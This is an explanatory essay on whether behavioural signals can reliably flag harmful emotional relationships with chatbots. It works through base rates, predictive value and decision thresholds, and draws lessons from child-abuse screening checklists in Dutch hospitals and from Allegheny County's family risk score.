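# Can observable behaviour reliably flag harmful relationships with chatbots?

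## What is being detected, and how the accuracy of a warning sign is measured

Some people turn to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI for company or comfort. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% use them for emotional support or advice. Some users come to depend on a chatbot in ways that damage the rest of their lives, and a few cases have reached the courts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from his offline activities before he died by suicide.

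Several groups want to identify people in harmful relationships with chatbots early. The companies that run chatbots can search their own records, parents can watch their children, clinicians can question their patients, and regulators can require companies to look. All of them rely on signals. A signal is something observable that a person or a program takes as evidence of a harmful relationship, such as a message, a run of sessions at three in the morning, or a teenager's withdrawal from friends. A flag is the decision that a user's signals warrant attention.

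Responses to a flag vary widely. Some are mild, like the measures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which include gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions and wider access to crisis hotlines. Others are more drastic, such as messaging a parent or calling the police.

### Use, attachment, reliance, overreliance and harm

People who discuss the problem often run five different things together, and a detector built for one of them may be useless for another.

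Heavy use means many hours, sessions or messages. A programmer may talk to a chatbot all day and feel nothing about it. The LLM-D12 questionnaire scores dependency on a chatbot for tasks separately from dependency on it as a relationship. Attachment is a bond with the chatbot, which the user may regard as a friend or partner. It can become obvious when the bond breaks. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or help with one's feelings, and it is not harmful in itself.

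The other two definitions come from a taxonomy by Nguyen and colleagues. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. The user cannot easily stop, puts the chatbot ahead of the people in their life, or hands important judgements over to it. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the user's relationship with the chatbot, such as distress the chatbot provoked or a marriage that broke down over it.

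Only overreliance and relational harm make sense as targets for detection. Flagging someone implies that they would be better off if something changed, and heavy use, attachment and emotional reliance give no reason to think so. If the target were emotional support from a chatbot, a perfect detector would flag one American adult in ten. OpenAI draws a similar line, between healthy engagement and signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Hours of use and affection may still be useful signals, if evidence shows that people who overrely on a chatbot display more of them than other users do.

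Overreliance describes how a person uses a chatbot, and relational harm describes what happens to the person. Either can occur without the other. Looking for overreliance lets a company act before anything has gone wrong, but it also flags people who would never have been harmed. Harm is a less disputable target, but a company that looks for it can act only after the harm has begun, and must also show that the chatbot caused it. Nguyen and colleagues exclude distress that the chatbot did not cause, such as that of a user who tells it about a death in the family, so detecting sadness is not enough to detect relational harm.

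It is hard to say where overreliance starts. When people use AI to help them make decisions, researchers can say that someone relied on it too much if the person followed wrong advice. Comfort can't be judged right or wrong in this way. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a limit based on intensity alone would require somebody to decide how much comfort is too much, and they define overreliance by its qualities instead. Under their definition, one person can be overreliant while another who spends the same number of hours with a chatbot is not.

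### Signals on the platform and signals at home

The company has records of how long each user spends on the service, how often they visit and the text of their conversations. It can search these records by machine, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts messages, conversations or users into categories. Most classifiers today are language models with written instructions. The records cover only the company's own service, so a user who divides the day between two chatbots looks like a moderate user of each. The text can also be misleading, because many people write fiction with companion chatbots and a declaration of love may be spoken by a character. Nguyen and colleagues removed transcripts that were purely role-play because the words need not reflect the user's own state of mind.

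Family, friends, teachers and colleagues see different signs, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from other people, and trouble at school or work. Studies of chatbot users have recorded all of these except trouble at work, which is a reasonable guess given the trouble at school. These signs are closer to relational harm than anything in a usage log, since several of them are harms. But they have many possible causes. A fifteen-year-old who sleeps badly and avoids friends may be depressed or bullied, and may use a chatbot because of it. A parent who notices these problems doesn't see the conversations, and the company that stores them learns about the problems only if the user mentions them.

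### The arithmetic of rare cases

To measure how accurate a signal is, researchers have to compare its flags with the truth about each user. The usual terms come from medicine, where *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a study of a diagnostic test should report. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing who has the condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag.

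Both figures start from people whose condition is already known. A parent who receives an alert, or a moderator with a queue of flagged accounts, starts from the flag and wants to know the chance that it is right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are real cases. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on the base rate, the share of the whole population that has the condition. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and p for the base rate,

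PPV = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

The term sp is the fraction of the population who are real cases and are flagged, and (1 − c)(1 − p) is the fraction who are not cases but are flagged anyway. When p is small, almost everyone is not a case, so even a low error rate among them can produce far more false flags than true ones.

Suppose a service has a million users and a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Assume first that one user in 1,000 is a real case. This rate is of the same order as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment.

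| | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases found | 900 | 90,000 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 10,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 8% | about 91% |

The test is the same in both columns, but at the lower base rate eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. Catching all 1,000 cases would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9%. Improving specificity would help far more. With sensitivity still at 90%, half of the flags would be right if specificity reached about 99.9%.

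Meehl and Rosen (1955) raised this problem about the psychological tests of their day in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, and complained that base rates were "virtually never reported". They also noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive value, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same mistake. With chatbots, the mistake would be to learn that most people who overrely on a chatbot talk to it at night, and to conclude that most people who talk to it at night overrely on it.

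The million-user test fails Meehl and Rosen's requirement at the lower base rate of one in 1,000. A company would classify 999,000 users correctly by flagging nobody, but only 989,910 by using the test. At a base rate of one in ten, the test is better, with 981,000 correct decisions against 900,000. An obvious weakness of this measure is that it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

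Real tests may well do worse than the one in the example, which has a likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the rate of false alarms among non-cases) of 90. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, reports pooled ratios between 6 and 10 for algorithms that predict these outcomes. At those ratios, between 0.06% and 0.10% of flags for suicide in the general population would be right. Among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, the figure would be 11% to 17%. For repeated self-harm in that group, with a base rate of 16%, it would be 53% to 66%. If a detector of harmful chatbot relationships had the same ratios, and the base rate were one in 1,000, about 0.6% to 1% of its flags would be right. This comparison may understate the detector's accuracy,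 because those algorithms forecast an event, while a classifier that reads a conversation may be looking for something already visible in it.

The base rate also depends on how long a period the prediction covers. *Suicide risk assessment*, a paper on the unpredictability of suicidal behaviour, gives a modelled example for patients who have just left psychiatric care. A prediction that covers a year produces about 77 false alarms for each correct one. A prediction that covers a single day produces at least 4,600, because very few of the patients who will die by suicide do so on any given day. Relational harm that comes as an event, such as a crisis or a break with the family, poses the same problem when the aim is to identify which users are in danger tonight. Overreliance lasts longer, so shortening the period lowers its base rate less.

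A classifier that is accurate on single messages can still wrongly flag many users. If its specificity is 99.9% per message, the company flags anyone with at least one suspect message, and errors are independent, a user with no problem who sends 50 messages has about a 5% chance of a false flag, and one who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Errors on one person's messages probably cluster, which would lower the second figure, but people who send more messages would still be flagged more often, so the system would again be detecting heavy use.

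### Screening and case-finding

The most direct way to improve the odds is to test people who are more likely to be cases. Child protection distinguishes between screening and case-finding. *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* (McTavish, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) defines screening as applying a standard set of questions or criteria to every child who presents, or to every child in a high-risk group. In case-finding, professionals stay alert to signs of maltreatment and look further when something about a particular child raises concern.

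Running a classifier over all conversations is screening, and the base rate of harmful relationships is lowest in this unselected group. Running it only on minors' accounts, or only on very long sessions, is still screening, but of a selected group. A clinician who asks about chatbots because a patient has stopped sleeping is doing case-finding. The base rate among such patients should be higher, so the same evidence is more likely to indicate a harmful relationship. The main argument for screening is that case-finding misses everyone whose trouble nobody notices.

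Two tests can be used in sequence. Suppose the 10,890 people flagged at a base rate of one in 1,000 are given a second test as accurate as the first. This would leave 810 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right, but missed cases would rise from 100 to 190. The gain depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first. A second classifier that reads the same text may well misjudge the same passages, whereas a conversation with the user adds new information. Bossuyt and colleagues also warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, how people come to be tested and which tests they have already had.

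### Who decides what a real case is

All these figures depend on a reference standard, and it is not obvious what that should be for harmful relationships with chatbots. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) compares fields by the quality of their "truth data". Medicine does fairly well, because surgeons and pathologists can examine tissue. Lie detection does badly, because courts make errors and even confessions may be false. Overreliance on chatbots is closer to lie detection, because the possible standards are the user's own account, a clinician's interview and the judgement of people who read the transcripts, and each can be wrong. When nobody can establish the true condition with certainty, a study can show only how well the test agrees with the reference standard. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes this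 limit for diagnostic research in general.

Swets and colleagues add that the test's result must not be used to decide the truth it is scored against, because that would inflate its measured accuracy. A milder version of this problem arises when annotators label the same transcripts that a classifier is given. Their labels can match the classifier's output perfectly while both miss a user who has stopped going to work and never mentions it.

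Measured accuracy also depends on whom the researchers check. A company would naturally review the accounts its test flagged, which gives the positive predictive value but not the number of cases the test missed. McTavish and colleagues describe the resulting error, verification bias, in studies that apply the reference standard only to children who have already aroused suspicion. Researchers can address this by also checking a random sample of unflagged people, but that is expensive when the condition is rare. In the million-user example, the 100 missed cases are scattered among 989,110 unflagged users, so a reviewer who examined 10,000 of them at random would expect to find about one.

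### How many false alarms are tolerable

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers a flag. Some people with the problem score lower than some people without it, so any threshold produces errors. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer. If doctors act whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2%, they might catch 95 and alarm 50. The test separates women with cancer from healthy women equally well at either threshold. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in its monitoring and accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

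The right threshold for a warning sign depends on what is done when someone is flagged. Doctors commonly reason about this with Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* restates its rule, which is that doctors should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. If H is the harm of acting on someone who does not have the condition and B the benefit of acting on someone who does, that point is H / (H + B), so for the same benefit, a safer procedure justifies a lower threshold and more false alarms. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) works backwards from a doctor's threshold to the judgement it implies. A doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer, but not below it, has in effect judged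 a missed cancer to be nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

For a test that says only yes or no, acting on every flag beats doing nothing when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. If a company is willing to send 100 needless break reminders to reach one person who needs one, its threshold is about 1%, and the test whose flags are right 8% of the time is well above it. If the same company thinks a needless police visit is as bad as a missed case, its threshold is 50%, and sending officers to all 10,890 flagged users would do far more harm than sending none. With a base rate of one in ten, the same test would exceed even the 50% threshold.

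The exchange rates in this illustration are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. A parent may accept many more false alarms than a teenager whose private conversations are exposed by one. The benefit of intervening is just as uncertain. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth giving to people whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same logic, a reminder that users dismiss without reading has too little benefit to justify even a trivial annoyance, however accurate the flag that triggers it.

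Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several graded actions available can set two or three thresholds on the same scale of probability, so a company need not use one threshold for everything. On the invented figures above, a flag would justify sending a reminder to all 10,890 people. It would justify a police visit to one of them only if further evidence about that person raised the probability from 8% to more than half.

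## Child abuse checklists in hospital emergency departments

Hospital staff have tried for decades to identify abused children from outward signs, a problem similar to detecting harmful relationships with chatbots. Abuse is hidden because the adult who brings a child to hospital may have caused the injury, and a toddler can't explain what happened. No test is conclusive, so staff rely on indirect signs, such as a fracture that doesn't fit the parents' story, but most children who show any one of these signs are not known victims of abuse. A wrong flag can subject an innocent family to a child protection inquiry.

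Missing a case can be far worse. *Is early detection of abused children possible?* (Bailhache, Leroy and colleagues, 2013) cites a French study of 53 infants who died suspicious or violent deaths. Post-mortem examinations found signs of earlier abuse, such as fractures of different ages, in 25 of them, but the authorities had known about only eight.

### SPUTOVAMO and Escape

Dutch emergency departments have had to screen every child for abuse since 2009, according to *Systematic Screening for Child Abuse at Emergency Departments* (Louwers, 2013). Many use a checklist called SPUTOVAMO, an acronym of its questions in Dutch. *Child abuse inventory at emergency rooms* (Sittig, Uiterwaal and colleagues, 2011) lists the six questions in the revised version: whether the injury fits the story and the child's age, whether the story stays the same, whether the parents delayed seeking help without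 a good reason, whether a top-to-toe examination raises suspicion, whether the child has had other unexplained injuries, and whether parents and child behave appropriately towards each other.

A nurse or doctor fills in the form after examining the child, and a single abnormal answer counts as a flag. A paediatrician then sees the child in the emergency department. Later the hospital's Child Abuse Team, a group of paediatricians and other specialists, discusses the case and refers the family to social services if necessary.

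Louwers and her colleagues developed a similar form, Escape, for children who come to hospital for any reason. It also has six questions, including "Is the history consistent?" and "Was seeking medical help unnecessarily delayed?" The nurse completes it at triage and tells the physician about any abnormal answer. The physician decides whether to refer the child to the Child Abuse Team, and may do so even if no answer was abnormal.

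The last question on the Escape form is whether anything else makes the nurse doubt the safety of the child or family. In the study that tested Escape, staff answered yes to this open question for 30 of the 55 children whom experts later classed as potentially abused, more than for any of the specific questions. Delay in seeking help, a classic warning sign, applied to only six of the 55. The form's accuracy therefore depended a good deal on the general unease of trained staff who saw the family in person.

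### A model of 100,000 injured children

McTavish and colleagues' systematic review of 31 studies is the fullest assessment of these tools. They rated 30 of the studies at high risk of bias and one at unclear risk. The studies can show how often a tool agrees with experts, but none measured whether children fared better because staff had used one, for example whether the abuse stopped or their mental health improved.

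The reviewers modelled 100,000 children under eight who arrive at an emergency department with an injury. They assumed that 2% had been physically abused, the low end of published estimates for emergency departments. They took the accuracy of the SPUTOVAMO checklist from *Value of systematic detection of physical child abuse at emergency rooms* (Sittig, Uiterwaal and colleagues, 2016), which, unusually, also checked a random sample of unflagged children. In the model, the checklist flags all 2,000 abused children and wrongly flags 13,230 others, so about 13% of flagged children have been physically abused. For neglect, also assumed to affect 2% of the children, it correctly flags 1,666, misses 334 and wrongly flags 13,034. Largely the same children are wrongly flagged for abuse and for neglect, because each child has only one form.

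McTavish and colleagues also estimate how many of the flagged children would receive help. American child welfare agencies substantiate 17% of reports, and 62% of children in substantiated cases get services. Applying both figures to the 2,000 abused children gives 211 who would receive help. This is probably too pessimistic, since the 17% covers all reports, including mistaken ones, and investigators should confirm real abuse more often than that. But even if they confirmed every real case, 1,240 children would receive services and 13,230 would have come under false suspicion.

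The figure of 13,230 is doubtful. In the study behind it, a panel of experts assessed all 100 flagged children and 620 of the 4,153 unflagged ones. The published specificity of 86.5% was calculated as if those 620 were the only unflagged children. But the checklist wrongly flagged 97 of about 4,250 children who had not suffered abuse, so its specificity was about 97.7%. The base rate is also uncertain, because the panel found only three physically abused children among 4,253, or 0.07%. The table shows how much the specificity and the base rate matter for physical abuse.

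| Per 100,000 injured children | Published model | Corrected specificity, base rate 2% | Corrected specificity, base rate 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused children | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 70 |
| Found by the checklist | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 70 |
| Wrongly suspected | 13,230 | about 2,240 | about 2,280 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 47% | 3% |

With the corrected specificity and the model's own base rate, nearly half of the flags would be right. With the base rate the panel found, the share falls to 3%, the same as in the four hospitals. The true base rate may lie between the two, because the panel used a narrow definition of inflicted injury and the study excluded children whose abuser admitted the abuse on arrival. Sittig and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of 1%, at which about 31% of flags would be right.

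The same correction lowers the checklist's sensitivity for neglect from the published 83% to about 43%. The panel identified five neglected children among those flagged and one in the sample of unflagged children. That one child represents about seven in the whole unflagged group. In the model, the number of neglected children missed would rise from 334 to more than 1,100.

### Accuracy figures that vary from study to study

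McTavish and colleagues compiled accuracy figures for versions of the SPUTOVAMO checklist, with sensitivity ranging from 15% to 100% and specificity from 30% to 98%. The versions differ a little, but most of this variation comes from how researchers chose the children they checked and what they counted as abuse.

In the study by Sittig and colleagues, the sensitivity of 100% is based on three abused children, all of whom the checklist flagged. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval starts at 29%. The true sensitivity may be even lower, because the interval ignores the unflagged children whom nobody checked. Finding no abuse in a sample of 620 unflagged children is statistically compatible with up to about 25 abused children among all 4,153 who were not flagged. If there were that many, the checklist would have caught three out of 28.

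The 15% sensitivity figure comes from out-of-hours general practice. Schouten, van Stel and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Checklist for Child Abuse in Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, followed 50,671 children, of whom the checklist flagged 108. They counted a child as a case if someone reported the child to child protection services in the next ten months. Nine of the flagged children were reported, as were 52 in a sample of 5,484 unflagged children, and nine out of 61 is 15%. But the sample included only about a ninth of the unflagged children. Across all of them, the researchers estimated 478 missed cases, which lowers the sensitivity to 1.8%.

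The checklist is only partly to blame for this. Emotional neglect was the most common kind of maltreatment in the reports, and a doctor who meets a child once has little chance of seeing it. Some of the maltreatment may also have begun after the visit.

*Screening for child abuse by using a checklist and physical examinations* (Teeuw and colleagues, 2019) reports the lowest specificity, from an Amsterdam hospital. It was 36% for the checklist alone and 30% for the checklist combined with a top-to-toe examination. Staff had completed 7,988 checklists, but the 36% figure is based on 193 children, and the expert panel was asked to diagnose those who had tested positive. A group chosen this way contains few of the ordinary, unflagged children who would have raised the specificity.

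Some of the variation also reflects disagreement about what the tools should find. Sittig and colleagues measured agreement among their three panel members on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.82 for inflicted injury, 0.40 for whether the family needed help from social services, and 0.07 for neglect. The panel members were nationally recognised specialists who had discussed the definitions beforehand and were reading the same files. Because they hardly agreed on which injuries were due to neglect, an estimate of a tool's sensitivity for neglect means little, even from a large study.

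### Verification bias and incorporation bias

The Escape study shows how a screening form can appear accurate because nobody looked for the cases it missed. Of 38,136 children who visited three hospitals, nurses completed the form for 18,275 and flagged 420. Physicians referred 89 of the screened children to the Child Abuse Teams, and an expert panel classed 55 of those 89 as potential abuse. The form had flagged 44 of the 55, so Louwers reports a sensitivity of 80%, with a specificity of 98%. The sensitivity figure leaves out any abused children whom physicians did not refer.

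McTavish and colleagues object that the reference standard was applied to only 55 of the 18,275 children. The thesis indicates that the panel reviewed all 89 files and judged 55 to be potential cases, but on either count it assessed fewer than one child in 200. The study treated all the others as not abused, so any abused child whom both the form and the physician missed was counted as a correct negative. Its 80% figure therefore describes children who had already worried a physician enough to be referred. If 2% of the screened children were victims, the rate assumed in the model, there were about 365 cases, and the 44 that both the form and the panel identified were 12% of them.

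This is verification bias, and its effect depends on whether researchers count unchecked children as not abused or leave them out. Counting them as not abused, as in the Escape study, hides missed cases and makes sensitivity look too high. Specificity hardly changes, because nearly all of those children really were not abused. Leaving them out, as in the Amsterdam figures, makes specificity look far too low. *Potential Child Abuse Screening in Emergency Department* (Dinpanah and Akbarzadeh Pasha, 2017), an Iranian study of Escape, is an extreme example. It screened 6,120 children, found 137 suspected victims and confirmed 35. According to McTavish and colleagues, only about 137 children received the reference standard, so the study had little chance of finding missed cases and its reported sensitivity of 100% was almost inevitable.

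In two later analyses, researchers searched official records for the missing cases. Louwers matched the patients of one children's hospital with reports to the regional Child Abuse Centre, which investigated such reports at the time. Within three months of their visit, 28 screened children appeared in the centre's records, and Escape had flagged only ten of them. The centre concluded that someone had used violence against four of the unflagged children reported by other professionals. Three of these four had come to hospital with symptoms of an infection, so the nurse may have had no suspicious injury to see.

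Hoedeman, Puiman and colleagues (2022), in *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, pooled data on 24,963 children from three Dutch studies to build a shorter form. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case; guessing would give 0.5. When they counted unchecked children as not abused, a model using three of the form's questions reached 0.79. When they added later reports about unflagged children, the number of cases rose from 102 to 209 and the area under the curve fell to 0.64. The 0.79 almost certainly overstates the form's accuracy, but the 0.64 may understate it, since a report made months later may have nothing to do with the hospital visit.

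The Escape study also let the test's result influence the standard it was scored against, an error called incorporation bias. The panel's files included the conclusion of the Escape form, so a flag may have made the experts more likely to suspect abuse. An American six-question screen for child sex trafficking had the same problem more directly, because its questions were part of the 17-item questionnaire that clinicians used to decide who was a victim. Sittig and colleagues avoided this bias by having research nurses delete the checklist result from every file before their panel saw it.

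### The case for checklists

Supporters of checklists argue that busy staff overlook abuse unless something prompts them to consider it. The best evidence for this is Louwers and Korfage's *Effects of systematic screening and detection of child abuse in emergency departments*, a study of 104,028 children in Dutch hospitals. As the hospitals trained nurses and the legal requirement took effect, the share of children screened rose from 20% to 67%. Staff suspected abuse in 0.5% of screened children and 0.1% of the others.

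Checklists may also make practice more consistent. Hoedeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which children with a completed form were about five times as likely to receive a top-to-toe examination. Schouten and colleagues add that a form leaves a record in the child's file, where a later doctor may notice a pattern, and that it gives doctors more than intuition to draw on when they begin a difficult conversation. A false alarm for abuse may also uncover another problem. Of the 100 flagged children whom Sittig and colleagues assessed, only three had inflicted injuries, but the panel thought that 33 needed help from social services.

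These results show that checklists make staff suspect abuse more often, but it is harder to establish whether they protect more children. The fivefold difference in detection counts suspicions, and a form that prompts suspicion will produce more of them whether or not they are correct. No one assigned children to screening at random, so screened and unscreened children may also have differed in other ways. The finding about social services is less impressive than it looks, because the panel thought nearly 12% of all the injured children needed such help, and the checklist found only about 7% of those children once the unflagged sample is scaled up.

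A randomised trial could settle much of this by comparing what happens to screened and unscreened children. McTavish and colleagues point out that researchers have run such trials of screening for partner violence, but not for child maltreatment. Schouten and colleagues, who tested SPUTOVAMO, recommend a checklist only as a way to raise awareness. Sittig and colleagues, who also tested it, advise hospitals that don't yet use a checklist to weigh its costs and social consequences before adopting one.

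### The harm of a wrong suspicion

The harm from false alarms is poorly measured. In the model of 100,000 children, every suspicion leads to a report and every report leads to a stressful investigation. McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that this may not happen outside a study, and that some parents and professionals have found reports helpful.

At the hospital that Louwers followed, the Escape checklist flagged 321 children. After examining them, physicians referred 25 to the hospital's own Child Abuse Team and reported eight to the Child Abuse Centre, which found grounds for concern in seven. The examination acted as a second test, using information that was not on the form, so reports were right far more often than flags. It also missed some cases. Other professionals later reported two more of the flagged children, and the centre judged one of them to be a victim of violence.

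Schouten and colleagues report that no family complained of harm from the screening of more than 50,000 children. This is only mildly reassuring, because the form flagged just 108 of them, and a family that felt accused might have stayed away without complaining. Sittig and colleagues list avoidance of healthcare among the possible harms of reporting. If a false alarm led a family to avoid care, the child could have less protection than before.

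Fear of false alarms can also cause missed cases. *Screening tools used by paediatric healthcare providers to identify child maltreatment* (Ejnell Bjursell, Wigert and colleagues, 2025) describes nurses who worry about what an unfounded report would do to a family. The review gives this fear as one reason professionals report too few cases, even in Sweden, where the law requires them to report their suspicions.

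### Current advice on screening and case-finding

The same 2025 review found 13 tools in 14 studies and concluded that none had undergone enough testing. Yet it graded the evidence for Escape as high, whereas McTavish and colleagues had graded the evidence on screening tools as low to very low. The high grade is based on the Dutch and Iranian studies of Escape, both of which McTavish and colleagues had included in their review and criticised.

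The two reviews assessed the studies by different criteria. Ejnell Bjursell and colleagues used a checklist designed for questionnaires about patients' health, which covers properties such as internal consistency and whether the questions address the whole subject. McTavish and colleagues used one designed for diagnostic tests, which covers who received the reference standard and whether the assessors knew the test result. The second checklist is the relevant one for judging how many abused children a form misses. The high grade does not correct the verification bias in either study.

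In its 2015 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) found no evidence to support universal screening and advised case-finding instead, as long as the assessment does not put the child at greater risk. Ejnell Bjursell and colleagues, citing a 2022 WHO text, report that the WHO still advises against screening all children in any healthcare setting, because asking every child about violence could cause serious harm.

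That objection applies only partly to the Dutch forms, which staff fill in about the child without asking the child about violence. The objection about accuracy still applies. Bailhache and colleagues applied three of the WHO's general criteria for a screening test. The test should find abused children before they suffer serious consequences, miss few of them, and wrongly flag few enough families to avoid stigmatising innocent carers. None of the tools in their 13 studies met all three criteria. In 11 of the studies, the tool recognised children only once they had clinical symptoms, and the few tests that caught more than 90% of cases also wrongly flagged more than 10% of the children who had not been abused.

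### What carries over to chatbots

A company that tests a detector of harmful chatbot relationships can easily repeat these errors. If it labels every flagged account but only a small sample of the rest, as the Dutch researchers did, it needs to scale the sample's results up to all unflagged accounts. Otherwise it will overstate the share of cases the detector finds, as happened with neglect. The company should also hide the flags from reviewers, because seeing them may sway their judgments. If there are only a handful of known cases, finding all of them is very little evidence that the detector works.

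The panel's disagreement about neglect suggests that emotional overreliance may also be hard to flag reliably. It resembles neglect more than it resembles a broken arm, because it is a matter of degree and shows in a pattern over time. Chatbot companies do have an advantage over emergency doctors, who see a child for perhaps an hour, because they may hold months of conversations with the same user. Adult users can also answer questions, which toddlers can't, though they may not answer frankly.

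Injured children are already a selected group, so the base rate of harm may be even lower for a detector that runs on all of a chatbot's users.

The largest difference between the hospital and chatbot cases is what happens after a flag. In a Dutch hospital, a flagged child is already in the building with a clinician, who can examine the injury, question the parents and drop the suspicion within the hour. This is why a checklist can be tolerable there even if only 3% or 10% of its flags are correct. A flagged chatbot user usually gets no such examination. The company may act on the flag automatically, or pass it to a reviewer who has never met the user and works from the same text the detector processed.

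## The Allegheny risk score for families reported to child services

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, looks for maltreatment at a later stage than the Dutch hospitals do. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) waits until someone reports a family, then uses a statistical model to help staff choose which reports to investigate. The county introduced this model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016 and was still using it in October 2026. The DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* calls it the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

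### From phone call to score

A teacher, relative or other caller reports a concern to a hotline. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool plays no part in those decisions. The county uses it for the remaining reports, which it may investigate or dismiss. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A caseworker gathers information, judges how much danger the child is in and recommends whether to investigate. The caseworker runs the tool only after making that recommendation. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

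The tool searches the county's linked records for everyone named in the report. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and birth records. The developers built 451 variables from these records, such as the number of earlier reports about the child and the months a parent has spent in the county jail. The model, a form of logistic regression that discards variables of little use, kept 126 of them. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20, where 20 means the estimated risk is in the top 5% of the data used to develop the model. Staff see only the highest score among the children in the report.

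If that score is above 17 and the report includes a child aged 16 or under, the tool flags the family as high-risk. The default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must give a written reason. About 24% of reports fall into this group. For a small group of reports with the lowest scores, the default is to dismiss them. For the rest, staff see the score without any recommendation.

### Removal from home as a proxy for maltreatment

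The model predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The county can count removals but often can't observe maltreatment, so the model uses removal as a proxy. This proxy is fairly demanding because a court has to agree, but it leaves out maltreated children who stay at home and includes any child whom the county removed without good reason. The county's website describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model estimates only the likelihood of court-ordered removal.

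The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, as a proxy for harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect frequent calls during a custody dispute, and because Black families are most over-represented at the reporting stage. The prediction also had not helped the tool identify children who were later injured.

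### Why half the flags are right

The second version has a published area under the curve of 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. The first version's figure was 0.77 to 0.78, which the developers admit was too high because siblings could appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.

The county acts when a score crosses a threshold, so the accuracy of the high-risk flag is more informative. In the test data, 47.6% of flagged reports led to a removal, and the flag caught 53.7% of all reports that led to one. These figures imply that about 21% of all reports led to a removal and that about 16% of the reports that did not were flagged. The table compares this with the same test applied to unselected families, assuming that one in 1,000 is a case.

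| Per 10,000 families | Reported families, base rate 21% | All families, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 2,110 | 10 |
| Cases found | 1,130 | about 5 |
| Cases missed | 980 | about 5 |
| False alarms | 1,250 | about 1,580 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 0.3% |

The tool is not especially good at telling cases from non-cases. Its likelihood ratio is about 3.4, lower than those of the suicide prediction algorithms discussed earlier. Nearly half of its flags are right mainly because callers tend to report families who are already at higher risk. Its error rates would differ among unselected families, probably with fewer false alarms, because many of those families have few records to search.

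A flag here also means something different from a flag on a hospital checklist, because the family is already under suspicion. Its chance of having a child removed is 21% before scoring, and this rises to 48% if the family is flagged or falls to 13% if it isn't. By Meehl and Rosen's count of correct decisions, the tool does slightly worse than flagging nobody, with 78% of decisions correct instead of 79%. But the county has to investigate some families and has a limited number of investigators, so a ranking can help it decide where to send them even if many flags are wrong.

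The 21% base rate probably overstates the rate among all reported families. The developers built and tested the model on the 45,801 child records, out of 82,211, that staff had chosen to investigate. Nobody knows how many of the other children would have turned out to be cases, so verification bias affects this tool too.

### Does the model only predict the county's own decisions?

Critics object that removal depends on the agency's decisions as well as the parents' behaviour. If caseworkers have been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, the model will score those families higher. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues, adds that the tool can influence the outcome it predicts. A high score can prompt an investigation, which can lead to a removal that then counts as a correct prediction.

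The developers responded by comparing scores with hospital records, which the agency does not control. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for injury and 1.46 times the odds of one for an abusive injury. As a check, they also looked at cancer, which maltreatment should not affect, and found no clear association among children overall.

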